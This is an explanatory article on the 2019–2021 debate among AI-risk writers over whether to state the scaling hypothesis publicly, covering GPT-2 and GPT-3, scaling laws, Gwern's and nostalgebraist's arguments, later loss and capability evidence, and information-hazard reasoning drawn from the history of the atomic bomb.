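# The debate over openly stating the scaling hypothesis, 2019–2021

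## Language models, scaling laws and the people who argued about them

The scaling hypothesis is the claim that simple neural networks gain more general abilities as they get more parameters, data and computation. Between 2019 and 2021, the most discussed evidence for it came from language models (the kind of program behind today's chatbots), especially OpenAI's GPT-2 and GPT-3. During those years, a fairly small group of writers who worried about the dangers of advanced AI argued over whether to say publicly that the hypothesis looked true. Some thought that saying so would push Google, DeepMind and others into a race. Others replied that these laboratories already knew, or that silence would leave safety researchers working on the wrong systems.

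### How a language model learns

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. A language model is a neural network that takes in a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives a probability to every token that could come next. Given "Jefferson was President after", a good model puts a high probability on "Washington". To write, the program picks a likely token, adds it to the text and predicts again.

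Training starts from random parameters. The computer runs the model on a passage, compares its prediction with the actual next token, and adjusts the parameters slightly to make that token more probable. It repeats this over billions of tokens. Nobody has to label the data, because the correct answer is the next token in the text, so much of the internet can serve as training material.

Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text, so lower is better. For one token, it is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. With natural logarithms, a probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69, one in ten gives 2.3 and one in a hundred gives 4.6. Researchers average the loss over a large body of text that they kept out of training. The average can't reach zero, because even the best reader can't always guess the next word.

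*The Scaling Hypothesis*, a 2020 essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen, describes what a language model learns as its loss, measured in bits per character, falls. Guessing blindly gives a loss of 8 bits. A model that has learned how often each letter occurs gets to about 5, and one that can spell gets to between 3 and 4, though it still writes gibberish. Sentences begin to make sense at around 2 bits, and people score roughly 0.7. Late in training, the improvements in loss become tiny. A model that always matches the name Janelle with "she" has a loss less than 0.02 bits per character lower than a model that guesses the pronoun at random. A small drop in loss can therefore reflect a real gain in ability, but nobody can tell from the number which ability improved.

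Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The usual unit in this debate is the petaflop/s-day, which is a quadrillion operations per second for a day. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) gives a rule of thumb of about six operations per parameter per training token. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, so the rule puts its training compute at a little over 3,600 petaflop/s-days. Gwern's essay gives the figure as 3,640.

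### GPT-2 and GPT-3

GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters, more than ten times as many as its predecessor, and learned from 40 gigabytes of text on 8 million web pages. OpenAI's announcement of 14 February 2019, *Better language models and their implications*, showed it writing coherent paragraphs and doing some translation, summarising and question answering, all without task-specific training. It was well behind specialised systems on the last three tasks. OpenAI at first released only a much smaller version, out of concern about misuse. The announcement nevertheless made a modest form of the scaling claim, saying that performance should rise further with more compute and data, and added that others had published similar hypotheses.

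GPT-3 followed in May 2020. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) described a model with 175 billion parameters. The largest earlier dense model, meaning one that uses all its parameters on every input, had 17 billion. GPT-3's design was close to GPT-2's, and it differed mostly in size, data and length of training. Its few-shot learning surprised readers. A user could put some examples of a task into the prompt, typically ten to a hundred, and GPT-3 would often do the task correctly without any change to its parameters. On TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, it scored 64.3% with no examples, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with several, which beat systems that had trained on the task under the same closed-book conditions. It remained weak at judging whether one sentence follows from another, and on some reading tests.

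OpenAI opened an interface to GPT-3 on 11 June 2020 as a private beta, with access on request (OpenAI, 2020), and did not drop the waiting list until November 2021 (OpenAI, 2021). Few people could try the model in the summer of 2020, and many of those who argued about it then knew it from the paper and from samples that others had posted.

### What the scaling laws say

Four months before GPT-3, in January 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI had published measurements of how loss depends on size. They trained language models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters (leaving out the table that turns tokens into numbers) on datasets of 22 million to 23 billion tokens. They also varied the shape of the networks, making some deep and narrow and others shallow and wide. Shape hardly mattered: across a wide range of shapes the loss moved by only a few percent. Scale mattered a great deal,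 and in a regular way. For a model with *N* parameters and plenty of data, the loss followed

$$L(N) = \left(\frac{N_c}{N}\right)^{0.076}$$

where *N_c* is a constant that depends on how one cuts text into tokens. Formulas of the same form, with other exponents, fitted the amount of data and the amount of training compute. A fitted formula of this kind is a scaling law. It is a power law, meaning that each doubling of the input lowers the loss by the same percentage, wherever one starts.

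| What grows | Exponent | Fall in loss per doubling | Growth needed to halve the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 0.076 | 5% | about 9,000 times |
| Data | 0.095 | 6% | about 1,500 times |
| Training compute, spent in the best way | 0.050 | 3% | about a million times |

The last two columns are calculated from the exponents, and the final one assumes that the laws hold that far. The table shows steeply diminishing returns, which a reader could fairly take as a reason for gloom about scaling. But the laws also make loss predictable, so a laboratory can train a series of cheap models, fit a line to the results and estimate the loss of an expensive model before paying to train it. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) argues that this predictability lowers the risk of investing in large models. That is also why people who feared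 a race cared about the laws.

Kaplan and colleagues also worked out how to divide additional compute between model size and data. Their fits imply that with ten times the compute, the model should be about five times larger and the data only about twice as large. Brown and colleagues at OpenAI write that, based on this analysis, they trained much larger models on many fewer tokens than was typical.

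"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" (2020) acknowledges that it has no theory to explain its formulas. It says the trends must eventually flatten because language is partly unpredictable, and that its equations contradict each other if extended far enough. It estimates that the contradiction occurs at roughly 10,000 petaflop/s-days of compute and a trillion parameters, though these figures could be up to ten times too high or too low. GPT-3's training compute later came within a factor of three of that estimate. The paper also leaves open whether lower loss would keep improving performance on tasks that people care about.

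Brown and colleagues trained eight models, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters. The loss stayed close to the predicted line over a further hundredfold increase in compute, and results on most tasks improved fairly smoothly. Individual abilities improved less predictably. Ganguli and colleagues point to three-digit addition, where GPT-3-type models with fewer than 6 billion parameters got under 1% right, a 13-billion-parameter model got 8% and the full model got 80%. Nobody could have predicted that jump from the loss curve. The scaling hypothesis therefore needs more evidence than the scaling laws, because it makes a claim about abilities and the laws describe only loss.

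The evidence for scaling was already public. Ganguli and colleagues trace the basic observation to work by Hestness and co-authors at the Chinese company Baidu in 2017, and to a quantitative version by Rosenfeld and co-authors in 2019. OpenAI published its measurements in January 2020 and the GPT-3 paper in May, both before that summer's forum debate, and anyone at Google or DeepMind could download them. Those who argued for discretion could not hide the data, but they could still avoid stating plainly and emphatically that the trend might run all the way to general intelligence, and that somebody with enough money should expect to get there. Even that idea did not stay confined to the forums. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) records a participant at a workshop on GPT-3 remarking that the growth in capabilities "feels like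 a law of physics or thermodynamics".

### The parties

OpenAI had bet on scale. It was founded in 2015, and Vanian (2020), in *Buzzy research lab OpenAI debuts first product*, names Elon Musk and the LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman among its first backers. By 2020 it had a for-profit arm alongside the original nonprofit and a billion dollars from Microsoft, as VentureBeat reported. Its stated mission concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), which its 2018 Charter defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

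People worried most about the reaction of two laboratories, Google Brain and DeepMind, both owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet. Google Brain was Google's in-house group for neural networks. DeepMind, a London company that Google bought in 2014, had its own leadership and research programme. The two stayed separate until Google merged them as Google DeepMind in 2023, so in this debate "Google" and "DeepMind" are different actors.

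Much of the argument took place on LessWrong, a public forum about reasoning and AI, and on its offshoot for specialists, the AI Alignment Forum. *Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum* (Habryka, 2018) presented the offshoot as a hub for technical research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people want. Anyone can read it, and everything on it also appears on LessWrong, but only 50 to 100 members could post without review in 2021, according to the forum's *Welcome & FAQ!* Those members included researchers at DeepMind and OpenAI. A post there about what DeepMind had failed to notice would reach people at DeepMind within hours, although the safety researchers who read the forum usually did not set budgets.

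Two of the institutions behind the discussion were the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and Open Philanthropy. MIRI, a nonprofit in Berkeley that Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000, worked mainly on the mathematical theory of reasoning and agency. Open Philanthropy was a grant-maker with a large programme on AI risk. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety* lists its 2017 grants of $30 million to OpenAI and $3.75 million to MIRI, so it was funding both the laboratory that would scale up language models and an institute taking a quite different approach.

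Neither Gwern, whose essay gave the debate its vocabulary, nor EleutherAI belonged to any of these bodies. EleutherAI says Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Leo Gao founded it in July 2020 as a chat server for people who wanted to replicate GPT-3 openly. In a history of its first year, the group calls alignment one of the most important problems of our lifetime and gives safety research as a main reason for building the models, because outsiders could not study systems that companies kept private.

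### Why people feared a race

A race here means competition that leads each developer to move faster and take less care. People in this circle expected the first very capable AI to bring its owner an enormous advantage, and they expected precautions to take time, so a developer who thought a rival was close would have a reason to skip them. OpenAI's Charter expresses the same fear of a "competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions", and promises to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that gets close to AGI first. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) had already put this worry into a small mathematical model. Each team has some capability and chooses how much safety to give up for speed. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and the less safety the winner kept, the likelier a disaster. Suppose there are two teams, each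 regards the other's success as no better than a disaster, and capability varies over as wide a range as safety. The model's formulas then give a disaster half the time if nobody knows any team's capability, and two-thirds of the time if each team knows its own. Armstrong and colleagues call this an information hazard, a risk that arises from spreading true information. They add that real AI teams were close to the ignorant case because nobody knew which routes led to AI. A persuasive public argument for scaling would change that. The model is crude, though, and leaves out safety researchers who would do better work if they knew which route was likely. Much of the later disagreement was about how much weight to give these researchers.

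### Chronology, 2019 to 2021

- **14 February 2019:** OpenAI announces GPT-2 and holds back the full model.
- **November 2019:** OpenAI releases the full GPT-2.
- **January 2020:** Kaplan and colleagues publish their scaling laws.
- **May 2020:** Brown and colleagues describe GPT-3.
- **11 June 2020:** OpenAI opens the private beta of its interface.
- **Mid-2020:** Gwern publishes *The Scaling Hypothesis*.
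- **July 2020:** Andy Jones posts "Are we in an AI overhang?" on LessWrong; EleutherAI starts.
- **1 January 2021:** EleutherAI publishes the Pile, a large open dataset for training language models.
- **21 March 2021:** EleutherAI releases GPT-Neo, with up to 2.7 billion parameters.
- **June 2021:** EleutherAI releases GPT-J, with 6 billion.
- **18 November 2021:** OpenAI removes the waiting list for GPT-3.
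- **December 2021:** DeepMind publishes Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters.

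## What the scaling hypothesis says and how it has fared

The name "scaling hypothesis" covered four claims, and people on both sides of the argument about publicity slid from one to another:

- Loss falls predictably as models get more parameters, data and computation.
- Falling loss brings new abilities.
- Architectures that already exist are enough for general intelligence.
- This will happen soon.

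A reader could accept any one of these claims and reject the ones below it. By mid-2020 OpenAI had measured how loss falls with scale, and few people disputed the measurements. GPT-3 was some evidence that abilities improve as loss falls, though people disagreed about how strong that evidence was. Nobody had comparable evidence about general intelligence or when it would arrive, but those were the claims that made people fear a race.

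### The strong and the weak version

In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Gwern distinguishes two positions. The strong scaling hypothesis is that an existing scalable architecture is enough. One candidate is self-attention, the mechanism in GPT-3 that lets each prediction draw on any earlier token in view. As networks of this kind are trained at ever larger sizes on varied data, more sophisticated behaviour should emerge, because at some point it becomes the easiest way to predict correctly. The weak scaling hypothesis is that scale matters, but researchers must still invent several parts, such as long-term memory or exploration, before scaling them up. Gwern attributed this view to DeepMind.

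The difference matters a great deal for secrecy because, if the strong version is true, a laboratory that wants general intelligence mainly needs money and the conviction to spend it, and a persuasive essay can supply that conviction. Under the weak version, it also needs discoveries that an essay about scale can't provide.

The idea was much older than GPT-3. The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in 1998 that research on intelligent machines had "marked time" for thirty of its first fifty years because it lacked computing power. As Gwern's essay recounts, Moravec expected affordable computers to reach the range between lizard and mouse in the 2010s and to rival a person in the 2020s. He expected supercomputers to reach these levels sooner, but thought their owners would reserve them for physics. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, gave the idea its best-known slogan in a short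 2019 essay, "The Bitter Lesson". Citing chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, Sutton argued that general methods which exploit more computation had repeatedly beaten methods built on human knowledge. Neither of them quite states the strong hypothesis, since Moravec's forecast is about hardware and Sutton's advice to prefer general methods leaves open whether anyone has found the right ones yet.

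### Why predicting text might require understanding

Gwern contributed an argument about what a text predictor has to learn. People write with causes, quantities and other people's motives in mind, so the next word often depends on them. Rohin Shah, then a researcher at DeepMind, gives a simple example in a summary of the essay for the Alignment Newsletter. Someone starts with six eggs and finds another fourteen, and the sentence breaks off just before the total. A model that can't add must spread its probability over many numbers, which raises its loss.

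Each skill of this kind helps only occasionally, so a model learns it late, once learning easier patterns no longer improves its performance.

Gwern also considers the objection that a model could memorise the answers, and argues that memorising is the simpler solution only early in training. A network can probably store tens of thousands of worked sums in the space that a general procedure for addition would take up. But the memorised table has to grow with every new sum in the data, and the procedure doesn't, so with enough text the procedure becomes the simplest way to predict arithmetic well. Gwern explains few-shot learning in the same way. The internet contains so many small tasks, each slightly different, that one routine for picking up a task from its context eventually becomes simpler than a separate routine for each. On this account, GPT-2 was too small, or trained too briefly,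 to reach that point.

Gwern estimates human prediction error at about 0.7 bits per character and puts the models of the time more than 0.4 bits behind. That gap consists of mistakes such as ice cream melting in a freezer, or a character who dies and keeps talking. Gwern then considers the limiting case, a model that predicts every string as well as a person could, including exam answers and mathematics tutorials. Gwern asks how anyone could say that such a model doesn't understand, and adds that it could in any case replace people in every job that consists of writing text. The last fractions of a bit would also be the most valuable. Gwern compares them to the rare choices in which people differ, a single one of which can put someone in prison, whereas nearly everybody can pick up a mug of tea.

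This argument describes what near-perfect prediction would require, but it doesn't establish that training will ever produce it, as Gwern acknowledges. Gwern writes that the argument "feels too much like a magic trick", and that computer science already has algorithms that could solve every problem in theory, but only on a computer bigger than the universe. Learning to reason from text might take more text than exists, or models a hundred orders of magnitude larger. The architecture might be incapable of abstraction, or training might keep absorbing facts without ever learning anything deeper. Shah also points to this gap between a clever argument and a demonstration.

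Gwern had expected further scaling to be hard to justify by about 100 billion parameters, but changed position when GPT-3 passed that size with the scaling curve still straight and with abilities that GPT-2 had lacked. Gwern's case therefore rests heavily on one comparison, between GPT-3's improvement over GPT-2 and the fall in loss that produced it.

### The loss calculation

Gwern took the size of that fall from a formula that Brown and colleagues had fitted to the GPT-3 family:

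$$L = 2.57 \times C^{-0.048}$$

Here *L* is the loss per token and *C* is training compute in petaflop/s-days. The formula gives a loss of about 1.73 for GPT-3's 3,640 petaflop/s-days, and about 1.24, or 28% lower, for a thousand times more compute. Gwern also guessed that GPT-3's error was about twice a person's, which puts human level at a loss of 0.86. By the formula, reaching that level would take about 2.2 million times GPT-3's compute.

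Gwern calculated GPT-2's loss from its perplexity, which is the number of equally likely next tokens that would produce the same loss. GPT-2's perplexity was about 10, and Gwern took the base-2 logarithm to get 3.32. He compared this with GPT-3's loss of 1.73 and concluded that GPT-3 had halved the loss.

But a base-2 logarithm gives bits, and the GPT-3 formula appears to use natural logarithms, as OpenAI's work on scaling laws does. The formula itself offers a check. Take a model of GPT-2's size and give it GPT-3's 300 billion tokens. By the rule of six operations per parameter per token, that takes about 31 petaflop/s-days, and the formula predicts a loss of 2.18. In natural units this is a perplexity of 8.8, close to GPT-2's measured 10. In bits it would be a perplexity of 4.5, far too good for a model of that size. The match is only approximate, because the two models trained and took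 their tests on different text, but it clearly favours natural units. With both models in the same units the comparison looks like this:

| | Loss, natural units | Loss, bits | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, measured | 2.30 | 3.32 | 10 |
| GPT-3, from the formula | 1.73 | 2.50 | 5.7 |
| 1,000 times GPT-3's compute | 1.24 | 1.80 | 3.5 |
| 2.2 million times GPT-3's compute | 0.86 | 1.24 | 2.4 |

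So GPT-3 cut the loss by about a quarter. Perplexity is what nearly halved.

The correction helps Gwern's case. Gwern asked what another 30% off the loss would bring, if the 50% between GPT-2 and GPT-3 had brought so much. Measured in the same units, the earlier drop was 25%, so a thousandfold increase in compute would reduce the loss slightly more than the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 did. Gwern didn't claim to know which abilities would come with that reduction, and added that nobody else seemed to know either.

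The human figure is much shakier. Gwern pieced it together from a few benchmarks, one of which relied on an unsourced estimate by OpenAI. It also conflicts with the essay's other human figure, 0.7 bits per character. A token averages about four characters of English, so that comes to about 2.8 bits per token, which would put GPT-3, at 2.5, already ahead of people. The two figures refer to different kinds of text, but the gap between them is too wide to predict from this calculation when a model would match a human reader. Gwern calls the extrapolation irresponsible. If the largest training runs had kept doubling every 3.4 months, as they did in the 2010s, they would have reached 2.2 million times GPT-3's compute in about 2027, which Gwern took as a reason to expect the doubling to stop. At 2020 prices, that much compute would have cost on the order of $10 trillion.

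### nostalgebraist's objections

The best-known sceptic in the forum debate, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, was an enthusiast for these models who ran a GPT-2 bot on Tumblr. Within days of the GPT-3 paper's release, and before Gwern's essay, nostalgebraist (2020) posted "GPT-3: a disappointing paper". nostalgebraist saw GPT-2 as the real advance, because it had shown what happens when one enlarges a transformer (the type of network that all the GPT models use), and thought GPT-3 only repeated this at a larger scale.

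The evidence for few-shot learning did not persuade nostalgebraist either. On SuperGLUE, a standard set of language tests, one worked example in the prompt helped, but further examples added little. The arithmetic tests came with fifty solved sums, and nostalgebraist asked what the fiftieth could convey that the first forty-nine had not. If the model already knew how to add, the examples weren't teaching it anything. If it was working out an unfamiliar system of rules from them, that would be a startling general ability, which Brown and colleagues did not claim. One experiment, which the paper treated as minor, did impress nostalgebraist. Given the definition of a made-up verb, "to farduddle", GPT-3 used it sensibly in a sentence, and it succeeded with all six invented words.

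Daniel Kokotajlo, a regular in the forum's debates about AI timelines, replied that OpenAI had predicted from GPT-2 that the same architecture would grow more capable with size, and that GPT-3 had confirmed the prediction. Another commenter, dxu, asked what nostalgebraist would have predicted in advance for a model of 175 billion parameters, and suspected that the lack of surprise was hindsight. nostalgebraist answered that existing trends had pointed to roughly this result. The paper's appendix mattered more, because on many individual tasks the few-shot curve had flattened by 175 billion parameters or was too noisy to read, and few-shot performance still fell short of fine-tuning (further training on examples of the task). Translation and some tests of common sense looked more promising. The two sides were partly answering different questions, since the trend could continue exactly as forecast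 without showing much about how far it would lead.

A year later nostalgebraist located the disagreement more exactly. *larger language models may disappoint you* (2021), drafted in July and posted unfinished in November, breaks the enthusiasts' case into four steps. Loss will keep falling with more compute and data. It could well fall all the way to the true randomness of text. A model that got there would have a large fraction of all human abilities. And the abilities will arrive within an amount of scaling that people can actually afford. nostalgebraist accepted everything except the last step. If each noticeable gain in intelligence takes ten times more compute, the argument is urgent. If it takes 10^100 times more, the argument is idle. The only evidence for the optimistic answer was that GPT-3 seemed smarter than GPT-2, and nostalgebraist doubted that anyone had measured this properly.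 (The draft quotes Gwern's line about the 50% fall in loss and lets the figure stand.)

GPT-3's few-shot scores were hard to interpret because prompting a language model does not reward it for correct answers. Its training rewards a likely continuation, which may be a wrong answer if the text looks like the work of someone who would get it wrong. A prompt therefore tests both whether the model can do the task and whether it can infer which task the user has in mind. Larger models improve at both, so few-shot scores understate what every model can do and may overstate what scale adds. On most of its tests, GPT-3 did about as well as a fine-tuned BERT-Large, a Google model some 500 times smaller. Either GPT-3 could do far more than its scores showed, or the extra size had added very little.

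nostalgebraist's other evidence came from reading tens of thousands of machine-written samples. Larger models went on for longer before they lapsed into nonsense, but the nonsense was just as complete when it came. In one GPT-3 sample, a Harry Potter plot summary, Dumbledore dies, turns up alive in the hospital wing, and gives way to a stray film review. nostalgebraist forecast that later models would be useful but "banal", no smarter in kind than GPT-2, and that little would come of their abstract reasoning.

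The most detailed reply came from janus, another pseudonymous researcher, whose prompting experiments nostalgebraist had cited with approval. janus pointed out that steady improvement on each token can produce a sudden improvement on a whole task. If a task takes 100 tokens and any single error ruins it, a model that gets each token right 90% of the time succeeds about once in 38,000 attempts. At 99% it succeeds more than a third of the time, and at 99.9% about nine times in ten. nostalgebraist had not considered this and thought it might explain the jump in arithmetic, but noted that ordinary prose, where most small errors aren't fatal, also runs to hundreds of tokens and improves smoothly.

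Before the draft appeared, nostalgebraist had added notes disputing parts of it. In May 2021, early results from BIG-Bench, a large collaborative test suite, had shown performance improving smoothly on some tasks and jumping on others at around 100 billion parameters. The draft had said such jumps were very hard to find.

nostalgebraist's reply to janus contained a more durable idea. Reasoning, as nostalgebraist experienced it, takes a babbler that produces candidate thoughts and a critic that throws most of them away. GPT-3 had only the babbler. Once it had written a bad step it had to continue from there. nostalgebraist expected real reasoning to come more easily from a language model inside some larger procedure than from a larger language model.

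### The loss claim since 2021

The claim that loss falls predictably with scale held up, but in March 2022 DeepMind replaced OpenAI's recipe for dividing compute between model size and data. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues trained more than 400 models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* and found that size and data should grow in equal proportion. With ten times the compute, they recommended a model about three times larger and about three times as much text, where Kaplan and colleagues had recommended a model about five times larger and twice as much text. To test this, DeepMind trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, on the same compute as the 280-billion-parameter Gopher, and Chinchilla did better on nearly every test. Their results imply roughly twenty tokens per parameter. GPT-3 had fewer than two, and by this rule its compute would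 have suited a model of about 50 billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens.

Chinchilla's formula also has a floor, a part of the loss that no amount of scale removes, which was 1.69 nats on DeepMind's text. Gwern had extrapolated along a curve with no floor. The two datasets differ, so 1.69 doesn't strictly rule out the essay's 1.24, but it makes 1.24, and especially 0.86, hard to take seriously as forecasts. In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* (2022), Gwern accepted the new laws and predicted that the parameter counts of dense models would stop rising, but insisted that the curves themselves had not bent.

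Pretraining losses kept falling. In November 2026 OpenAI published the loss of its models since GPT-3.5 from pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, measured on a fixed sample of the company's own code. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) lists about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4, and values below 0.8 since then. Because the test text is code, these figures aren't comparable with GPT-3's 1.73. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted a line with one bend to the data and found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, took the release as rare evidence from inside a closed laboratory that pretraining had not stalled. It is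 good evidence of that, but it doesn't test the scaling laws, because it plots loss against date, and a laboratory can lower its loss over time with better methods as well as with more compute.

### Do abilities follow loss?

Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, now describes the field much as Gwern did, writing in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that most other techniques harness an intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of data. But loss, the measure of a model's prediction error, is no longer a sufficient guide to its capability because of reinforcement learning. In this later stage of training, the model attempts problems, and the process strengthens whatever led to good results. Since late 2024, laboratories have used it to train "reasoning models", which write out long chains of working before they answer.

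In a response to Pachocki, Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, and objects that it leaves out the reinforcement stage. This is Jared Kaplan of the 2020 scaling laws, now Anthropic's chief science officer. The Japanese site oaoage reproduces some of the post's figures in *Anthropic の研究* (2026), with scores on a general index of capability:

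| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 are both ordinary chat models. GPT-4.5 has a loss 0.028 lower than GPT-4o's and scores ten points higher, as the scaling hypothesis predicts. The reasoning model o1 scores more than fifteen points higher than GPT-4o, but its loss is no lower.

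Two other estimates suggest how much progress comes from outside pretraining. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* (2026), Ivanov found that among reasoning models with freely downloadable parameters, scores at a fixed pretraining loss rose 52% as fast as the best scores overall, with an uncertainty range of 35% to 75%. Ivanov is unsure whether this holds for closed laboratories. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best scores on its own index grew almost twice as fast over what it calls the last two years as over the two years before. It dates the change to 2024, around the rise of reasoning models. In a later comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, nostalgebraist argues that each leading laboratory's pace doubled in this way once, OpenAI's in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025, and suspects that large-scale reinforcement learning was the cause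 in both cases.

Some predicted benefits of scale have not appeared. In 2022 Gwern expected the largest vision models to resist adversarial examples (images altered to fool a network) without further research, and a note added in 2025 lists that prediction as unproven.

nostalgebraist's record is mixed too. The forecast that little would come of these models' abstract reasoning was wrong: OpenAI reports that a model with a loss of about 0.76 started producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. The idea that reasoning needs a critic as well as a babbler has aged much better. Reasoning models can write a step, check it and go back. They do it in the same stream of text, though, with a transformer, and without the separate outer program that nostalgebraist had in mind.

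### Are existing architectures enough?

The strong hypothesis can be read in two ways. One reading is that bigger text predictors alone would be enough. The laboratories no longer rely on this, since they all add reinforcement learning. The other is that nobody would have to invent a new kind of network, which has held up well. Today's systems descend from the transformer, and reinforcement learning is an old, general method that itself improves with compute. Gwern's essay had already described an agent built around a much larger transformer and trained by reinforcement learning on thousands of tasks. The weak hypothesis, which held that researchers would have to invent a list of brain-like modules one at a time, describes what happened less well than the strong one does.

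Still, scale contributed less than the enthusiasts of 2020 expected. Kaplan writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years, and that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations in training. That is at most about 320 times GPT-3's compute, whereas Gwern's hypothetical next step was a thousand times and the guess for human level was 2.2 million times. Someone relying on the 2020 formula alone would have expected much weaker models from so little compute. Compute still matters, and Kaplan calls it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. But the role of algorithmic progress weakens the idea that a rival needs only money and a published essay, because some of that progress came from know-how that laboratories could keep to themselves.

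### How soon?

Better algorithms also made the predicted dates earlier. In 2020, the claim that this would happen soon had the weakest support of the four, since it rested on Moravec's hardware estimates and a few extrapolated lines. Direct measurements now support it. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared trends on four measures of capability and found strong evidence of acceleration in three. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports fast gains in the skills that AI research requires, and growing difficulty in measuring them. According to overfeed.news, OpenAI expects further transformative capabilities when loss reaches 0.68 to 0.70. Reaching that range from 0.76 would take about five or six months at the rate of decline that Cotra and colleagues measured for 2026.

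## When knowing that something is possible is the secret

Gwern's essay contained no code, training data or instructions for building a large network, and nearly all its measurements came from papers that anyone could download. It isn't obvious how such a text could do harm. The argument that it could be harmful draws on an older literature about dangerous knowledge, especially the example of the atomic bomb.

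### Information hazards

The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined the term "information hazard" in *Information Hazards* (2011). By his definition, only true information can be an information hazard, so the scaling hypothesis is one only if it is true, or close enough to true. If it were false and an essay about it led Google to spend a hundred million dollars on a training run, the main harm would be the wasted money.

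Bostrom sorts these hazards partly by what passes from one person to another. A data hazard involves specifics, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen or the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon. An idea hazard involves only a general idea. The thought of using fission to make a bomb may be all the guidance a well-prepared developer needs, and merely demonstrating that something is possible can make others more likely to copy it. An attention hazard can arise even when the ideas and data are already public, because someone looking for a way to do harm has countless options to search through, and pointing out a good one shortens the search. Bostrom also lists an evocation hazard, where a vivid description has effects that dry prose would not. This might apply to Gwern's essay, which covers much of the same evidence as Kaplan and colleagues' paper but in a very different tone.

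Bostrom doesn't estimate how serious such harms are or weigh them against the benefits of knowledge, so calling a statement an information hazard doesn't settle whether it should be made. He also warns that clumsy suppression often backfires, because an adversary who notices the effort may infer that the idea is valuable. *The Scaling Hypothesis* contains an example from 1940, when *Scientific American* ran an article on the atomic bomb called "Don't Worry—It Can't Happen" after some scientists had stopped talking about the subject and their silence had made the public nervous.

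### Four things to give away

Bostrom's categories don't single out the willingness to pay, which mattered a great deal in this debate. A person who talks about a new technology can give away the idea that it might work, evidence that it does, a method for building it, or the conviction to spend money on it.

| | Atomic bomb | Large language models |
|---|---|---|
| Idea | A chain reaction in uranium could power a weapon | Larger networks will become generally capable |
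| Evidence | The explosions of 1945 | Scaling laws and GPT-3's test results |
| Method | How to separate the rare kind of uranium and design the weapon | Network design, data, training settings, software for running many chips together |
| Conviction | Paying for the factories | Paying for a much larger training run |

An idea, proof that it works, and the money to pursue it can arrive years apart. Gwern quotes the physicist Edward Teller's memory of a conference at Princeton in March 1939, where participants discussed an atomic weapon and whether to develop it in secret. Niels Bohr objected that nobody could separate the rare form of uranium without turning the whole country into a factory. When Bohr later came to Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, he told Teller that the Americans had done just that. In 1939, physicists had the idea and a rough sense of what the method would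 cost, but they did not yet have proof or anyone willing to pay for the factory.

Gwern's essay added little to the idea of scaling, which Moravec and Sutton had anticipated and OpenAI had stated in a modest form when it announced GPT-2. It added some evidence by gathering scattered results from language, images, games and robotics into one argument, but it reported no new training experiments. It also suggested some methods, such as letting the model see more text at once and training it on images and video.

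Gwern's essay mostly offered conviction. Gwern estimated that models with trillions of parameters might cost $10 million to $100 million. A version of GPT-3 scaled up a hundredfold would cost at most a hundredth of what the Manhattan Project did, and Gwern ridiculed researchers who found that absurd. In Bostrom's terms, this makes the essay much more an attention hazard than an idea hazard. Its danger depended on whether anyone with a large budget was still undecided and would read it.

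Openly stating the scaling hypothesis also revealed much less than OpenAI itself did. Bostrom describes a country so far ahead in weapons that it may do better to hold back. If rivals soon learn of each new generation of weapons, developing them faster won't widen the country's lead, and both sides will reach more destructive weapons sooner. By that reasoning, OpenAI was responsible for the main leak when it chose to build GPT-3 and publish the results.

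### Wiener and the atomic bomb

Gwern opens the essay's section on the future with two quotations. One is from *The Human Use of Human Beings*, first published in 1950 by Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics. Wiener begins with code-breaking, where the most valuable thing to know about a message is that it isn't gibberish. He thinks science works the same way. A scientist who knows that a problem has an answer approaches it with a different attitude and is already "some 50% of his way toward that answer". Wiener argues that the one secret about the atomic bomb America might have kept was that it could be built, and that America gave this away to every potential enemy. He thinks other countries would then need only a few years to build one, because able scientists and laboratories exist all over the world.

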